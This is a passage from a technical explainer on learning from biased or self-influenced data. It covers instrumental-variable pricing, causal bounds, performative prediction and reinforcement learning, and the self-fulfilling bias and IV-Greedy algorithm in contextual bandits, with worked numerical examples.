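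Nambiar and colleagues also used three years of sales records from a chain of department stores. For one group of products, ordinary regression gave a price coefficient of 0.028, implying that higher prices increased demand, while two-stage least squares gave −0.383. They then built a demand model from the records and used it to simulate 35 weeks of pricing by each algorithm. The algorithm with random price shocks earned 7–20% more than the one without shocks, and 3–20% more than ordinary regression with shocks.

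No customer ever saw these prices, and the demand model may be inaccurate. The model used average prices in other districts as an instrument to estimate the effect of price. That instrument would fail if an unrecorded fashion raised both prices and demand everywhere. The model's predictions were also typically off by 32–42%.

The method assumes that a price change has the same effect on demand whatever the product's features, and that today's price doesn't affect later demand. Customers who stock up during a random discount would make demand look more sensitive to price than it is. Like the bonus lottery, the random price shocks can't correct a measurement error that the action itself causes.

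### Causal graphs and bounds

A learner that has only old records and no instrument has to make assumptions about how the data arose. These assumptions can be drawn as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and a two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. For the loan officer described earlier, arrows run from the bank statements to both repayment and the decision to lend.

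If the database includes the statements, the graph shows that the lender should adjust for them. The formula, in the form that Ge and colleagues give, is

P(R | do(A = a)) = Σ P(R | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where do(A = a) means setting the action to a for everyone, and the sum runs over the values of the confounder Z. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 applicants had safe-looking statements and 90% of them repaid. Of the other 80, 40% would repay. If the lender had approved a few of those 80 and found this out, the formula would give 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 50%, the correct rate for lending to everyone. But it works only if Z covers every confounder, which the lender has to know from outside the data. Bareinboim and colleagues describe causal knowledge of this kind as indispensable.

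If the database leaves out the statements, no formula can recover the 50%, but the lender can still put bounds on the repayment rate. It knows that 18 of the 20 borrowers repaid but nothing about the other 80 applicants, so the rate from lending to everyone must lie between 18% (if none of the 80 would repay) and 98% (if all would). In the casino, records of ordinary gambling alone would put each machine's average payout rate between 7.5% and 57.5%, so they couldn't show which machine is better.

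An instrument can narrow the bounds even without homogeneity. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome*, explain that when people don't fully comply with a randomised treatment, the data generally can't determine its exact effect. They credit Balke and Pearl (1994) with the tightest possible bounds for outcomes that take a limited number of values. For a simple version of such bounds, suppose a random recommendation leads 80% of people to take a new drug, and 60% of those recover. If everyone took the drug, at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% would recover, and at most 68%, because we don't know how many of the 20% who refused it would have recovered with it.

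Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to Markov decision processes. Their learner has records of a demonstrator who may have seen things that the learner can't. Let p be the share of times that the demonstrator took action a in state s. A lower bound on the action's value, Q_low(s, a), is the sum of two parts:

- p × (average reward after a + γ × expected Q_low of the best action in the next state)
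- (1 − p) × (lowest possible reward + γ × Q_low of the best action in the worst state)

The records contain the result of action *a* only for the cases where the demonstrator took it. In the other cases, where the demonstrator may have had a hidden reason for acting differently, the learner assumes that *a* would have led to the worst possible result. This gives a lower bound for each action, and the learner chooses the action with the highest one.

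For example, suppose there is only one state, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator took the best-looking action half the time and always earned 1. At γ = 0.95, ordinary Q-learning would value this action at 20, but the lower bound on its value is 10. If the demonstrator had taken it 10% of the time, the first part of the formula would have much less weight. The learner therefore tends to avoid actions that the demonstrator rarely took, even if they are good.

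Li, Zhang and Bareinboim tested a neural-network version on the video game Pong. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner couldn't see the opponent. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better than they were. Standard algorithms trained on these records failed to learn an effective policy. The new algorithm learned to aim for the corners and played about as well as the demonstrator. Across twelve Atari games, it did better than the standard algorithm in every game where the demonstrator's extra information created confounding.

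The method needs no instrument, but it requires a known lower limit on rewards and assumes that the recorded reward is the one that matters. The proof also assumes that hidden factors are independent from one step to the next. In Pong, the opponent's position carries over between frames, so the proof doesn't apply, and the evidence that the algorithm works there is experimental.

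## Where repeated retraining settles (from 2016)

A learner without an instrument or a causal model may keep refitting its model to the data its latest decisions produced. Two general theories describe where this process can settle. In the one from economics, the world stays the same but the learner's model of it is usually wrong. In the one from machine learning, the learner's predictions change the world it is trying to predict.

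### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a paper they completed in 2016, studied agents whose models may leave out the truth altogether. Such an agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- Its actions are the best ones according to its beliefs.
- Its beliefs fit the data from those actions at least as well as any others its model allows.

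The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures fit by comparing the true distribution of outcomes with the one the agent expects. Each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it, so a seller's beliefs about prices she never charges don't affect the fit.

In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price, for revenue of 68, and 2 units at the high one, for revenue of 20. Demand at these prices fits the line 42 − 4p, where p is the price, but she considers only lines a − bp with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. If she always charged 2, her best-fitting line would be 40 − 3p. It correctly predicts 34 sales at a price of 2, but it predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so she would raise her price. If she always charged 10, every best-fitting line would predict higher revenue at 2, so she would cut her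 price.

The only equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 10 once in every 36 periods. Her best-fitting line is then 40 − 3.33p, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price, so she sees no reason to change the mixture. Rothschild's firm went wrong because it stopped experimenting, but this seller keeps trying both prices forever and her estimates for both remain wrong.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that at least one equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, and that if behaviour settles, it settles at an equilibrium. However, learning may never lead to some of these equilibria. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the possible end points further.

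A wrong model can also lead to the right action. Suppose a worker's tax rate rises with income, but she believes the rate on extra income is constant. Under Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions, her estimate of that rate equals the true average rate on extra income at her current level of effort, so she works the right amount. If she instead takes this rate to be her total tax divided by her income, which is lower, she works too much.

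### Overconfidence and misguided learning

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, applied this idea to people who overrate themselves. Suppose a manager's output is her own ability plus her team's, minus a loss if she gives the team the wrong amount of freedom. The right amount equals the team's ability, and each unit too much or too little reduces output by 0.8 units. (Their model has a smooth loss curve, but a straight line makes the arithmetic easier.) Her ability and the team's are both 10, but she is certain hers is 11.

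She starts by giving the team the right amount of freedom, 10, and expects an output of 21. On average she gets 20. Since she never doubts her own ability, she lowers her estimate of the team's to 9.4 and reduces its freedom to match. Output falls to 19.6, although she expected 20.4, so she lowers her estimate again, to 9.0, and tightens control further. This continues until she rates the team at 5, when output is 16, the 11 + 5 she expects.

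The table compares her with an underconfident manager, who is certain that her own ability is 9.

| Belief about own ability (truth: 10) | Final estimate of team if freedom stays at 10 | Final estimate of team if she adjusts freedom | Final output if she adjusts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 9.4 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 15 | 10.6 | 19.6 |

The overconfident manager's error about the team grows much larger when she acts on her beliefs, because she blames the team for losses that her own control causes. The underconfident manager gets better results than she expected, credits the team and gives it too much freedom. The resulting loss lowers her estimate of the team, which brings it closer to the truth. Heidhues and colleagues proved that in this kind of model, an underconfident person's long-run loss is smaller than her error about herself, while an overconfident person's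 loss can be any multiple of it. The damage also grows when getting the decision right matters more. If each unit of error lowered her results by 0.9 instead of 0.8, the overconfident manager would end up rating the team at 0.

She has no obvious reason to doubt herself, because average output matches her prediction and the remaining errors look like ordinary noise. An experiment would reveal her mistake. She believes output would fall if she gave the team more freedom than 5, but it would rise by 0.8 for every extra unit.

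A manager's overconfidence does no harm if output depends only on effort and on the total ability of the manager and her team. She then underrates the team by as much as she overrates herself, so she gets the total right and chooses the right effort.

If the manager were also willing to learn about her own ability, the result would depend on her evidence. Heidhues and colleagues consider someone who sees both total output and how much more she contributed than the rest of the team, after any losses. Adding the two gives twice her ability, so accurate records would correct her overconfidence. But people tend to exaggerate their own contributions. If she overstates the difference by 2, her estimate of her ability settles at 11, and she still rates the team at 5.

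Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, studied people who learn about their own ability and work harder when they feel confident. If they believe that effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence, and are underconfident on average. If they believe that effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident on average.

The laboratory results in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* support Heidhues and colleagues' theory. Letting overconfident participants experiment and gather new information didn't help them and sometimes made things worse.

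### Wrong beliefs from a correct model

The overconfident manager goes wrong because she holds one belief that no evidence can change. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, showed that a learner with a correct model and no such fixed belief can end up in much the same position.

Say an advertiser's sales average 10 + 10x, where x is her spending on a campaign that costs x²/2. She knows that sales follow a straight line a + bx, but not what a and b are. Her best choice is to set x equal to her estimate of b, so ideally she would spend 10 and earn a profit of 60. If she believes that sales are 35 + 5x, she spends 5 and expects to sell 60 units. She does sell 60 on average, for a profit of only 47.5. In fact, her results will confirm any belief that satisfies

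a = 10 + 10b − b²

In the example, she overestimates her sales without advertising and underestimates the campaign, much as the manager overrates herself and underrates the team.

Kaji and colleagues proved that for a broad class of learners, including this advertiser, the estimate of b converges to a wrong value with probability one. As her estimate settles down, her spending varies too little for her to learn b. The proof requires her action to respond smoothly to her beliefs, and to respond to changes in belief that she can't check with data from her current action. A controller steering to a target doesn't meet the second requirement, because it changes its action only when its prediction at the current action changes. The theorem alone doesn't determine how large the error will be. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) studies learners who also take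 the value of information into account.

### Predictions that change what they predict

If a bank rates a borrower as risky and therefore charges more interest, the borrower becomes more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and develops a general theory of what happens when the learner keeps retraining on the results.

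For example, suppose a shop gives a product more shelf space when it forecasts higher sales, and more shelf space leads to more sales. If the forecast is θ, average sales are m + eθ. After each period the shop uses the latest average as its new forecast:

θ(t+1) = m + eθ(t)

With m = 60 and e = 0.4, a first forecast of 60 leads to sales of 84, then 93.6, then 97.4, and so on towards 100. Sales match the forecast when it equals m/(1 − e), here 60/0.6 = 100. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this point by e, so the forecasts converge to it whenever e is between −1 and 1. If e is negative, as when drivers stay at home because heavy traffic is forecast, the forecasts alternate above and below this point as they converge.

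Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for a model θ. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying the model, and let ℓ(z; θ) be its loss on an observation z, such as squared error.

- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself. If the learner retrains on those data, it gets the same model back.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when the learner judges every model on the data which that model would produce.

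In the shop, both definitions give 100, because the forecast changes average sales but not how much they vary. They differ if a prediction also affects how predictable the outcome is. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a fraction 0.5 + θ of students in a strong group will pass an exam, and 0.5 − θ of those in a weak group. The predictions influence the students, making the true rates 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and correctly predicts pass rates of 75% and 25%. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and predicts 83% and 17%, although the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated predictions make the results less uncertain. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the weak group's pass rate is lower under this model than under the stable one.

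### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem needs three conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** Changing the model by one unit moves the data distribution by at most s. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss with respect to the model changes by at most β when the model or an observation changes by one unit.
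- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards everywhere, so that its slope increases by at least c for each unit of change in the model.

Suppose two models are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most sd, so the slope of the average loss at any point differs by at most βsd. Since that slope increases by at least c per unit, the two retrained models are at most (sβ/c)d apart. If s is less than c/β, every round of retraining brings the models closer, and the process converges to a single stable model. For the shop's squared error, β and c are both 2 and s is |e|, so the condition is |e| < 1, as before.

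Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold. In one example without strong convexity, the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, no matter how weakly the data respond to it. They also proved that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, stable and optimal models are at most 2Ls/c apart.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one can speed up convergence and make it possible in more cases. If e is −1.2, for instance, retraining on only the latest period overshoots by more each time, but retraining on the last two periods together converges.

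### Randomising between models

A stable model may not exist if outcomes respond abruptly to predictions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less, and that all students graduate with help and none without it. If the model predicts that everyone will fail, everyone gets help and graduates. Retraining on those outcomes produces a model that predicts success, so nobody gets help and everyone fails. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Real responses can also be abrupt. In Wisconsin's public schools, researchers found a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff of a prediction model.

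Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that a learner can always avoid this problem by choosing at random among its past models. The learner must train with an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero on any sequence of data, including data that respond to its own predictions. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data. After T rounds, no single model beats the random mixture by more than the regret divided by T, on average over the data that the mixture produces. The mixture is therefore approximately stable, however the population responds.

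If the school retrains on all its data so far instead of only the latest, its predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Half the students graduate. The mixture of these models is stable, but if the school predicted failure for everyone, it would be wrong every time and all its students would graduate.

Randomising also avoids a computational problem. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium once sβ/c is even slightly above 1. Computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists for finding Nash equilibria.

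Farina and Perdomo argue that their result helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. This is true in that the learner eventually has no reason to change its mixture of models. But if the shop had e = 1.2 and a maximum forecast of 1,000, its forecasts would rise to 1,000 and stay there, which also counts as stable.

### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to Markov decision processes in which the learner's policy changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it creates, while an optimal policy earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment that policy creates.

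The simplest example has a single state and two actions. A radio station, for instance, could play new songs a fraction θ of the time and old hits otherwise, with listeners enjoying the hits more when they hear more new songs. A new song is worth 0.5 − 0.2θ and a hit 0.5 + 0.2θ. At θ = 1/4, new songs are worth 0.45 and hits 0.55, for an average of 0.525, the highest possible. A station that measures these values correctly but treats them as fixed will switch entirely to hits, which lowers the average to 0.5. Playing only hits is stable because new songs are then also worth 0.5.

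To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty to the learner's objective, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared (discounted) numbers of visits to each combination of state and action. This makes the policy respond more gradually when the environment changes. They proved convergence if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2s_r + 5S·s_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and s_r and s_p measure how sensitive the rewards and the transition probabilities are to the policy. With 10 states, γ = 0.95 and both sensitivities at only 0.001, λ would have to exceed 3 million. If no reward is above 1, the total discounted reward is at most 20, so the penalty would leave the rewards with almost no influence on the policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations a λ of 1 could be enough. In these, the learner steered a character through a grid while other agents could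 override its moves. Retraining failed to converge when the other agents responded too abruptly or the penalty was too small.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extended the convergence result to problems with too many states to list in a table. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the earlier work for aiming only at stable policies, and looked for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Guarantees of reaching the optimal policy exist, but they need additional assumptions.

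Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found that randomising between policies works here only in a weaker sense than it does for predictions. Mandal's algorithm always reaches local stability, which means that no change of actions looks worthwhile when states are weighted by how often the current policies visit them. A much better route through rarely visited states therefore hardly counts. Global stability takes such routes into account, and Mandal constructed a case in which no mixture of policies achieves it. If the policy can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range, a learner can get close to global stability, but some gap may remain however long it learns.

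### Performative effects and biased rewards

The learner records outcomes correctly in all these performative models. A stable model can therefore be right about the world it helped produce, even if another model would have produced a better world. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learner can always make accurate predictions efficiently, however those predictions influence the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

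The bonus manager has a different problem. Suppose the true effect of a bonus is 60, and each unit of her estimate adds 0.4 units of inflation to the next one, because she pays larger bonuses when she thinks they work better. Her estimates then follow the same equation as the shop's forecasts, and they too settle at 100. The shop really does sell 100 units, but 40 of the manager's 100 exist only in the scores.

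The shop can check its forecast by counting its sales. The manager's estimate will look just as accurate if she checks it against next month's scores, so to find the error she would need a valid instrument or some measure of the latent reward, such as how often customers come back.

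## Independent rounds and self-fulfilling bias (2021)

The bonus manager's estimates settled at one wrong value. In a contextual bandit there can be several, and early luck can decide which one a learner reaches. Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*, proved this for contexts that are independent from round to round, and designed an algorithm that uses instruments to recover the true values. They also argued that ordinary exploration can't correct the error, which is true of the learners they studied. In their own example, though, a learner that compares the arms differently can correct it without an instrument.

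### A safe arm and a risky arm

Suppose a news website shows each visitor one of two articles. The safe article is worth a known amount c to the site, whoever reads it. The sports article, the risky arm, is worth αv, where v is the visitor's age on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is positive but unknown. For either article, the site records a reward equal to the article's worth plus an error ε, which can depend on age. For instance, clicks also depend on a reader's free time, which varies with age and which the site doesn't record.

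If the site knew α, it would show the sports article whenever αv is greater than c, or equivalently, when v is above c/α. It has only an estimate α̂, so it uses the cutoff c/α̂ instead. Each time it shows the sports article, it then re-estimates α by ordinary regression on all the sports rounds so far.

Now suppose α̂ has settled down. New data on the sports article come only from visitors above the cutoff, so the regression slope is

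α̂ = Cov(v, R | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂)

In these rounds R = αv + ε, which gives

α̂ = α + Cov(v, ε | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂)

The estimate appears on both sides because it sets the cutoff, which determines the data used to compute the estimate. A long-run estimate must therefore be a fixed point. Li and colleagues call the difference α̂ − α the self-fulfilling bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-fulfilling Bandits* by Li, Luo and Zhang, used the name only for the part of this difference that exceeds the bias ordinary regression would have on a random sample.

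To see where the extra part comes from, let I be 1 when the site shows the sports article and 0 otherwise. The recorded reward in any round is then

R = c + αvI − cI + ε

If the site picked articles by tossing a coin, its choice I would be unrelated to the error, and only vI would be endogenous. But a greedy site picks the article based on v, which is correlated with the error, so I becomes endogenous too. Li and colleagues call this endogeneity spillover.

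### Three fixed points

In their numerical example, c is 1, α is 15, and v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average error at each v is a cubic curve. Solving their equations for its coefficients gives

E[ε | v] = −14.33 + 115.33v − 213.33v² + 111.11v³

This averages zero over all visitors. It is strongly negative for the youngest, reaches almost +5 near v = 0.39, and drops below zero again for older visitors.

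Let s be the cutoff, so that the site sees sports results for v between s and 1. Over that range, a regression of v² on v has slope 1 + s, and a regression of v³ on v has slope 0.9 + 1.2s + 0.9s². Putting in the coefficients, the slope of the error is 2 − 80s + 100s². Since s = 1/α̂, the fixed-point equation becomes

α̂ = 17 − 80/α̂ + 100/α̂²

Multiplying by α̂² and collecting terms gives (α̂ − 2)(α̂ − 5)(α̂ − 10) = 0, so the fixed points are 2, 5 and 10. With a cutoff of zero, the right-hand side is 17, which is what ordinary regression would give if the site showed the sports article to everyone or to a random sample.

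A site with cutoff s loses 15v − 1 on each visitor between 1/15 and s, which comes to 7.5(s − 1/15)² per round on average. (The formula also holds for cutoffs below 1/15.)

| Estimate of α | Cutoff for v | Slope of the error above the cutoff | Loss per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | −13 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −10 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −5 | 0.008 |
| 15 (true value) | 0.067 | | 0 |
| 17 (random sample) | 0.059 | +2 (all visitors) | 0.0005 |

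The best possible average is 7.53 per round. A site stuck at 2 loses 19% of that, while a site stuck at 10 loses about 0.1%. A large error in the estimate matters only if it moves the cutoff past many visitors.

Li and colleagues simulated 500 greedy learners, and most of them ended near 2 or 10. The equation explains why they avoid 5. At an estimate of 5.5, the new data have a slope of 5.76, which pulls the estimate up and away from 5. At 4.5 the new data have a slope of 4.16, which pulls it down. Near 2 and 10 the pull is towards the fixed point, as long as the learner averages new data with old. (If it discarded its old data at each step, it would overshoot around 2 by more each time.)

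They prove more generally that for any list of n values above c, some error curve has exactly those values as its fixed points. The proof works like the example. With v spread evenly and an error curve of degree n, the fixed-point equation is a polynomial of degree n, and one can solve for the coefficients that give it the chosen roots. Attracting and repelling fixed points alternate, so a greedy learner can settle at only about half of them, but n can be as large as one likes, and the values can lie as far from α as one likes. A learner at a wrong fixed point takes the wrong action in the same share of rounds forever, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

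Li and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why similar firms keep different practices and perform differently for years, a puzzle in organisational economics. The theorem shows that such errors are possible but doesn't show that they are common. In the example, the average error for the youngest visitors is −14.3, nearly as large in magnitude as the sports article's greatest true value of 15.

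The example also depends on an odd feature of the learner. The formula Cov/Var gives the slope of a line with an intercept, but the learner ignores the intercept when it decides. At the fixed point of 2, it values the sports article at 2v, which averages 1.5 over the visitors who are shown the article, while the rewards it records for them average 11.1. Its slope fits the data, but its predictions are far too low on average. If it instead fitted a line through the origin, as its own model implies, the same error curve would leave only one fixed point, at about 15.6, with almost no loss. The theorem would still hold, because a different error curve, with more terms, can trap the new learner. In practice, a useful first check for such a trap is to compare average predictions with average results.

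### How IV-Greedy works

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called IV-Greedy, an algorithm that needs an instrument that shifts the context without affecting the error. In slides about the work, they give the example of a shop whose visitors are older and more willing to buy when consumer sentiment is high. The shop's promotions or its ranking among search ads could serve as instruments if they change who visits without changing consumer sentiment.

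With K arms and T rounds in total, the algorithm has three phases:

1. For a number of rounds proportional to log T, it picks arms at random. It then estimates each arm's coefficients by two-stage least squares (2SLS), using only that arm's rounds.
2. For another stretch proportional to log T, it picks the arm that looks best according to those estimates, which it keeps fixed.
3. From then on, it always picks the arm that looks best, and after each round it re-estimates all the coefficients together by a joint 2SLS on the data since the end of phase 1.

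Running 2SLS separately for each arm works in phase 1 but fails once the choice of arm depends on the context. For example, let a promotion z and consumer sentiment u each be +1 or −1, decided by separate coin tosses. Let v = z + u, and let the error be u. If the learner picks the risky arm unless v = −2, its data for that arm come from three equally likely combinations of (z, u): (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

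In these rounds, sentiment averages 0 with a promotion and 1 without one, because without a promotion only high sentiment could have brought v above the cutoff. The instrument is therefore correlated with the error among the rounds the learner selected, although it is unrelated to the error overall. Between rounds with and without a promotion, v differs by 1 on average and the recorded reward αv + u differs by α − 1, so separate 2SLS gives α − 1. Ordinary regression on the same three combinations gives α + 0.5, which is closer to α, so the instrument makes the estimate worse in this case.

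Joint 2SLS includes the missing combination, (−1, −1), in which the learner picked the safe arm. If the safe payoff c is known, subtracting it from the safe rounds makes every record equal αvI + u, where I again marks the risky arm. Over all four combinations, sentiment averages zero both in rounds with a promotion and in rounds without one. Between these two groups, the average record therefore differs by α and the average vI differs by 1, so the estimate, which is the ratio of these differences, is α.

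When no payoff is known, each arm has its own set of coefficients, and the learner's choices make all the corresponding regressors endogenous. The algorithm therefore needs about as many instruments as there are coefficients across all arms. Li and colleagues suggest deriving extra instruments from existing ones, for example a variable that is 1 when the original instrument exceeds some threshold. This requires the error to average zero at every value of the original instrument.

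Phase 2 protects the joint estimate while it is based on little data. If phase 3 began immediately, a few unlucky rewards could make the learner abandon one arm for good, as can happen with a purely greedy learner. Li and colleagues proved that if phase 2 has a fixed length, however long, one arm's estimate fails to converge with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows. The expected regret is then proportional to T. Making phase 2 last C log T rounds avoids this because the chance of a misleading sample falls exponentially with the phase's length. It shrinks like e^(−kC log T) = T^(−kC), where k is a positive constant. If C is large enough, this chance shrinks faster than the possible loss grows.

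### What the guarantee requires

Li and colleagues prove that the regret of IV-Greedy grows only as log T, and that its estimates approach a normal distribution around the true values, which makes ordinary confidence intervals valid. They assume the following:

- Contexts, instruments and errors are independent across rounds and come from one distribution. The contexts and instruments are bounded, and very large errors are very rare.
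- The instruments are uncorrelated with the error over all rounds.
- Under the best policy, the instruments still predict each arm's regressors well enough to tell all the coefficients apart.
- Contexts in which two arms are almost equally good are rare. The probability that their values differ by less than x is at most proportional to x.

The last assumption, known as the margin condition, explains why regret grows slowly. After t rounds, the estimates are typically off by about 1/√t, so the learner picks a wrong arm only if the arms' values are about that close. The values are that close with probability about 1/√t, and a wrong choice then loses about 1/√t in reward. The expected loss in round t is therefore about 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T over T rounds.

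The hard part of the proof is showing that the estimates improve at this rate, since each one depends on data that all the earlier ones helped to select. Li and colleagues prove it one round at a time. If all the estimates so far have been accurate, the learner has picked wrong arms only when the arms were nearly tied, so its data are close to what the best policy would have produced, and the next estimate is accurate too.

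They tested the algorithm in 1,000 simulated runs of 20,000 rounds each. Arm 1 is worth 1 + 4x + 4d and arm 2 is worth 8 + 2x + 2d, where x is exogenous and d is correlated with the error. Besides IV-Greedy, with 50 rounds each for phases 1 and 2, they ran three rivals, each of which also started with 50 random rounds:

- **Separate 2SLS** is greedy and estimates each arm by 2SLS on its own data.
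- **OLS-UCB** uses ordinary regression for each arm, plus a bonus for arms whose value is uncertain.
- **Randomise-then-commit** runs 2SLS once after the random rounds and never updates.

The table gives the results for the two coefficients on d and, across all six coefficients, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

| Method | Arm 1 (true value 4): bias | Standard deviation | Arm 2 (true value 2): bias | Standard deviation | Interval coverage |
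| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IV-Greedy | −0.009 | 0.68 | −0.001 | 0.03 | 95–96% |
| Separate 2SLS | −0.58 | 0.10 | −0.89 | 0.12 | 0.3% |
| OLS-UCB | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0% |
| Randomise-then-commit | −0.19 | 2.08 | −0.13 | 0.85 | 91–95% |

IV-Greedy was the only method whose regret levelled off, with regret following log t closely. Its advantage in estimation was less consistent. Its estimates of arm 1's coefficient on d were right on average but varied so much that their typical error, about 0.68, was the same as OLS-UCB's and larger than separate 2SLS's. Arm 1 is the better arm only when x + d is above 3.5, which is true in a minority of rounds. The simulation was also a favourable test, because the instruments were valid by construction.

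Other researchers have used instruments in bandits that explore more. Zhang and colleagues designed ε-BanditIV and proved that its expected regret grows no faster than k√T, where k is the number of instruments. *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression* (2023) introduced OFUL-IV, which adds 2SLS to OFUL, a standard algorithm for linear bandits. In simulations of 5,000 rounds with endogenous features, its estimates had almost ten times less squared error than OFUL's, and its regret was much lower.

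### Can ordinary exploration help?

Li and colleagues distinguish ordinary exploration, which randomises the arm after the visitor has arrived, from what they call causal exploration. Causal exploration changes how the contexts are generated, for instance through a random promotion, and so creates an instrument. They say that ordinary exploration can't correct self-fulfilling bias, because ordinary regression remains biased even if the learner picks every arm at random. OLS-UCB explores and still performs poorly, which fits this view.

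The bias can be split into two parts, as in their earlier definition. Random choice would give an estimate of 17, a bias of +2. The greedy site's estimate of 2 is 15 lower, and this second part exists only because the average error is a curve. If it were a straight line, as it is, for example, when v and ε are jointly normal, its slope would be the same above every cutoff, and selecting visitors by age would not change the estimate. In the curved case, the site is fitting a straight line to a curve, so its estimate depends on which part of the curve its data cover.

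Ordinary exploration can remove this further part. If the site sometimes picks articles at random and weights its data by inverse propensity, the data represent all visitors, whatever the current cutoff. Its estimate then converges to 17 from any starting point. The loss from the wrong cutoff falls from as much as 1.41 per round to 0.0005, while choosing at random in 1% of rounds adds a loss of only about 0.03 per round. Exploration can therefore remove most of the loss in Li and colleagues' example without an instrument.

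Weighting doesn't help with the first part, which can be just as harmful. Suppose the average error were −13(v − 0.5). This is a straight line, so every sample of visitors, selected or random, would give an estimate of 15 − 13 = 2 and a loss of 1.41 per round.

Even then, a learner that explores can find the best policy without an instrument, because in this model the same error affects both arms. The table shows the average the site would record for visitors of a given age in the original example.

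| v | Average error | Safe article, recorded | Sports article, recorded | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −9.09 | −8.09 | −8.34 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −4.82 | −3.82 | −3.32 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 11.39 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | −2.33 | −1.33 | 11.17 | 12.5 |

Each difference equals 15v − 1, the true advantage of the sports article. In general, if g(v) is the average error at v, random choice between the arms gives

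E[R | v, risky] − E[R | v, safe] = (αv + g(v)) − (c + g(v)) = αv − c

The learner doesn't need g. It has to estimate each arm's average recorded reward with a flexible model instead of a straight line, then compare the arms at the same v. It also has to use the safe article's recorded rewards, even though that article's true value is known. If it compared the sports article's recorded rewards with the safe article's true value of 1, it would switch at v = 0.153 instead of 0.067 and lose 0.06 per round.

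The same argument applies to Li and colleagues' simulation. For visitors with the same x and d, the expected error is the same for both arms, so assigning the arms at random and comparing the results would reveal the true difference of 2x + 2d − 7. None of the four methods they tested makes this comparison.

Others had already turned the idea into an algorithm. Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, assume that each reward is a linear function of the chosen arm's features plus a term common to all arms. This common term can be any bounded function of the context, and can even change from round to round in response to the learner's past choices. Their estimator subtracts from the chosen arm's features the average over the arms the learner might have picked. With two arms and equal chances, this amounts to multiplying the recorded reward by +1/2 for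 the risky arm and −1/2 for the safe one. At a given v the average result is

1/2 × 1/2 × (αv + g(v)) − 1/2 × 1/2 × (c + g(v)) = (αv − c)/4

and the common term is gone.

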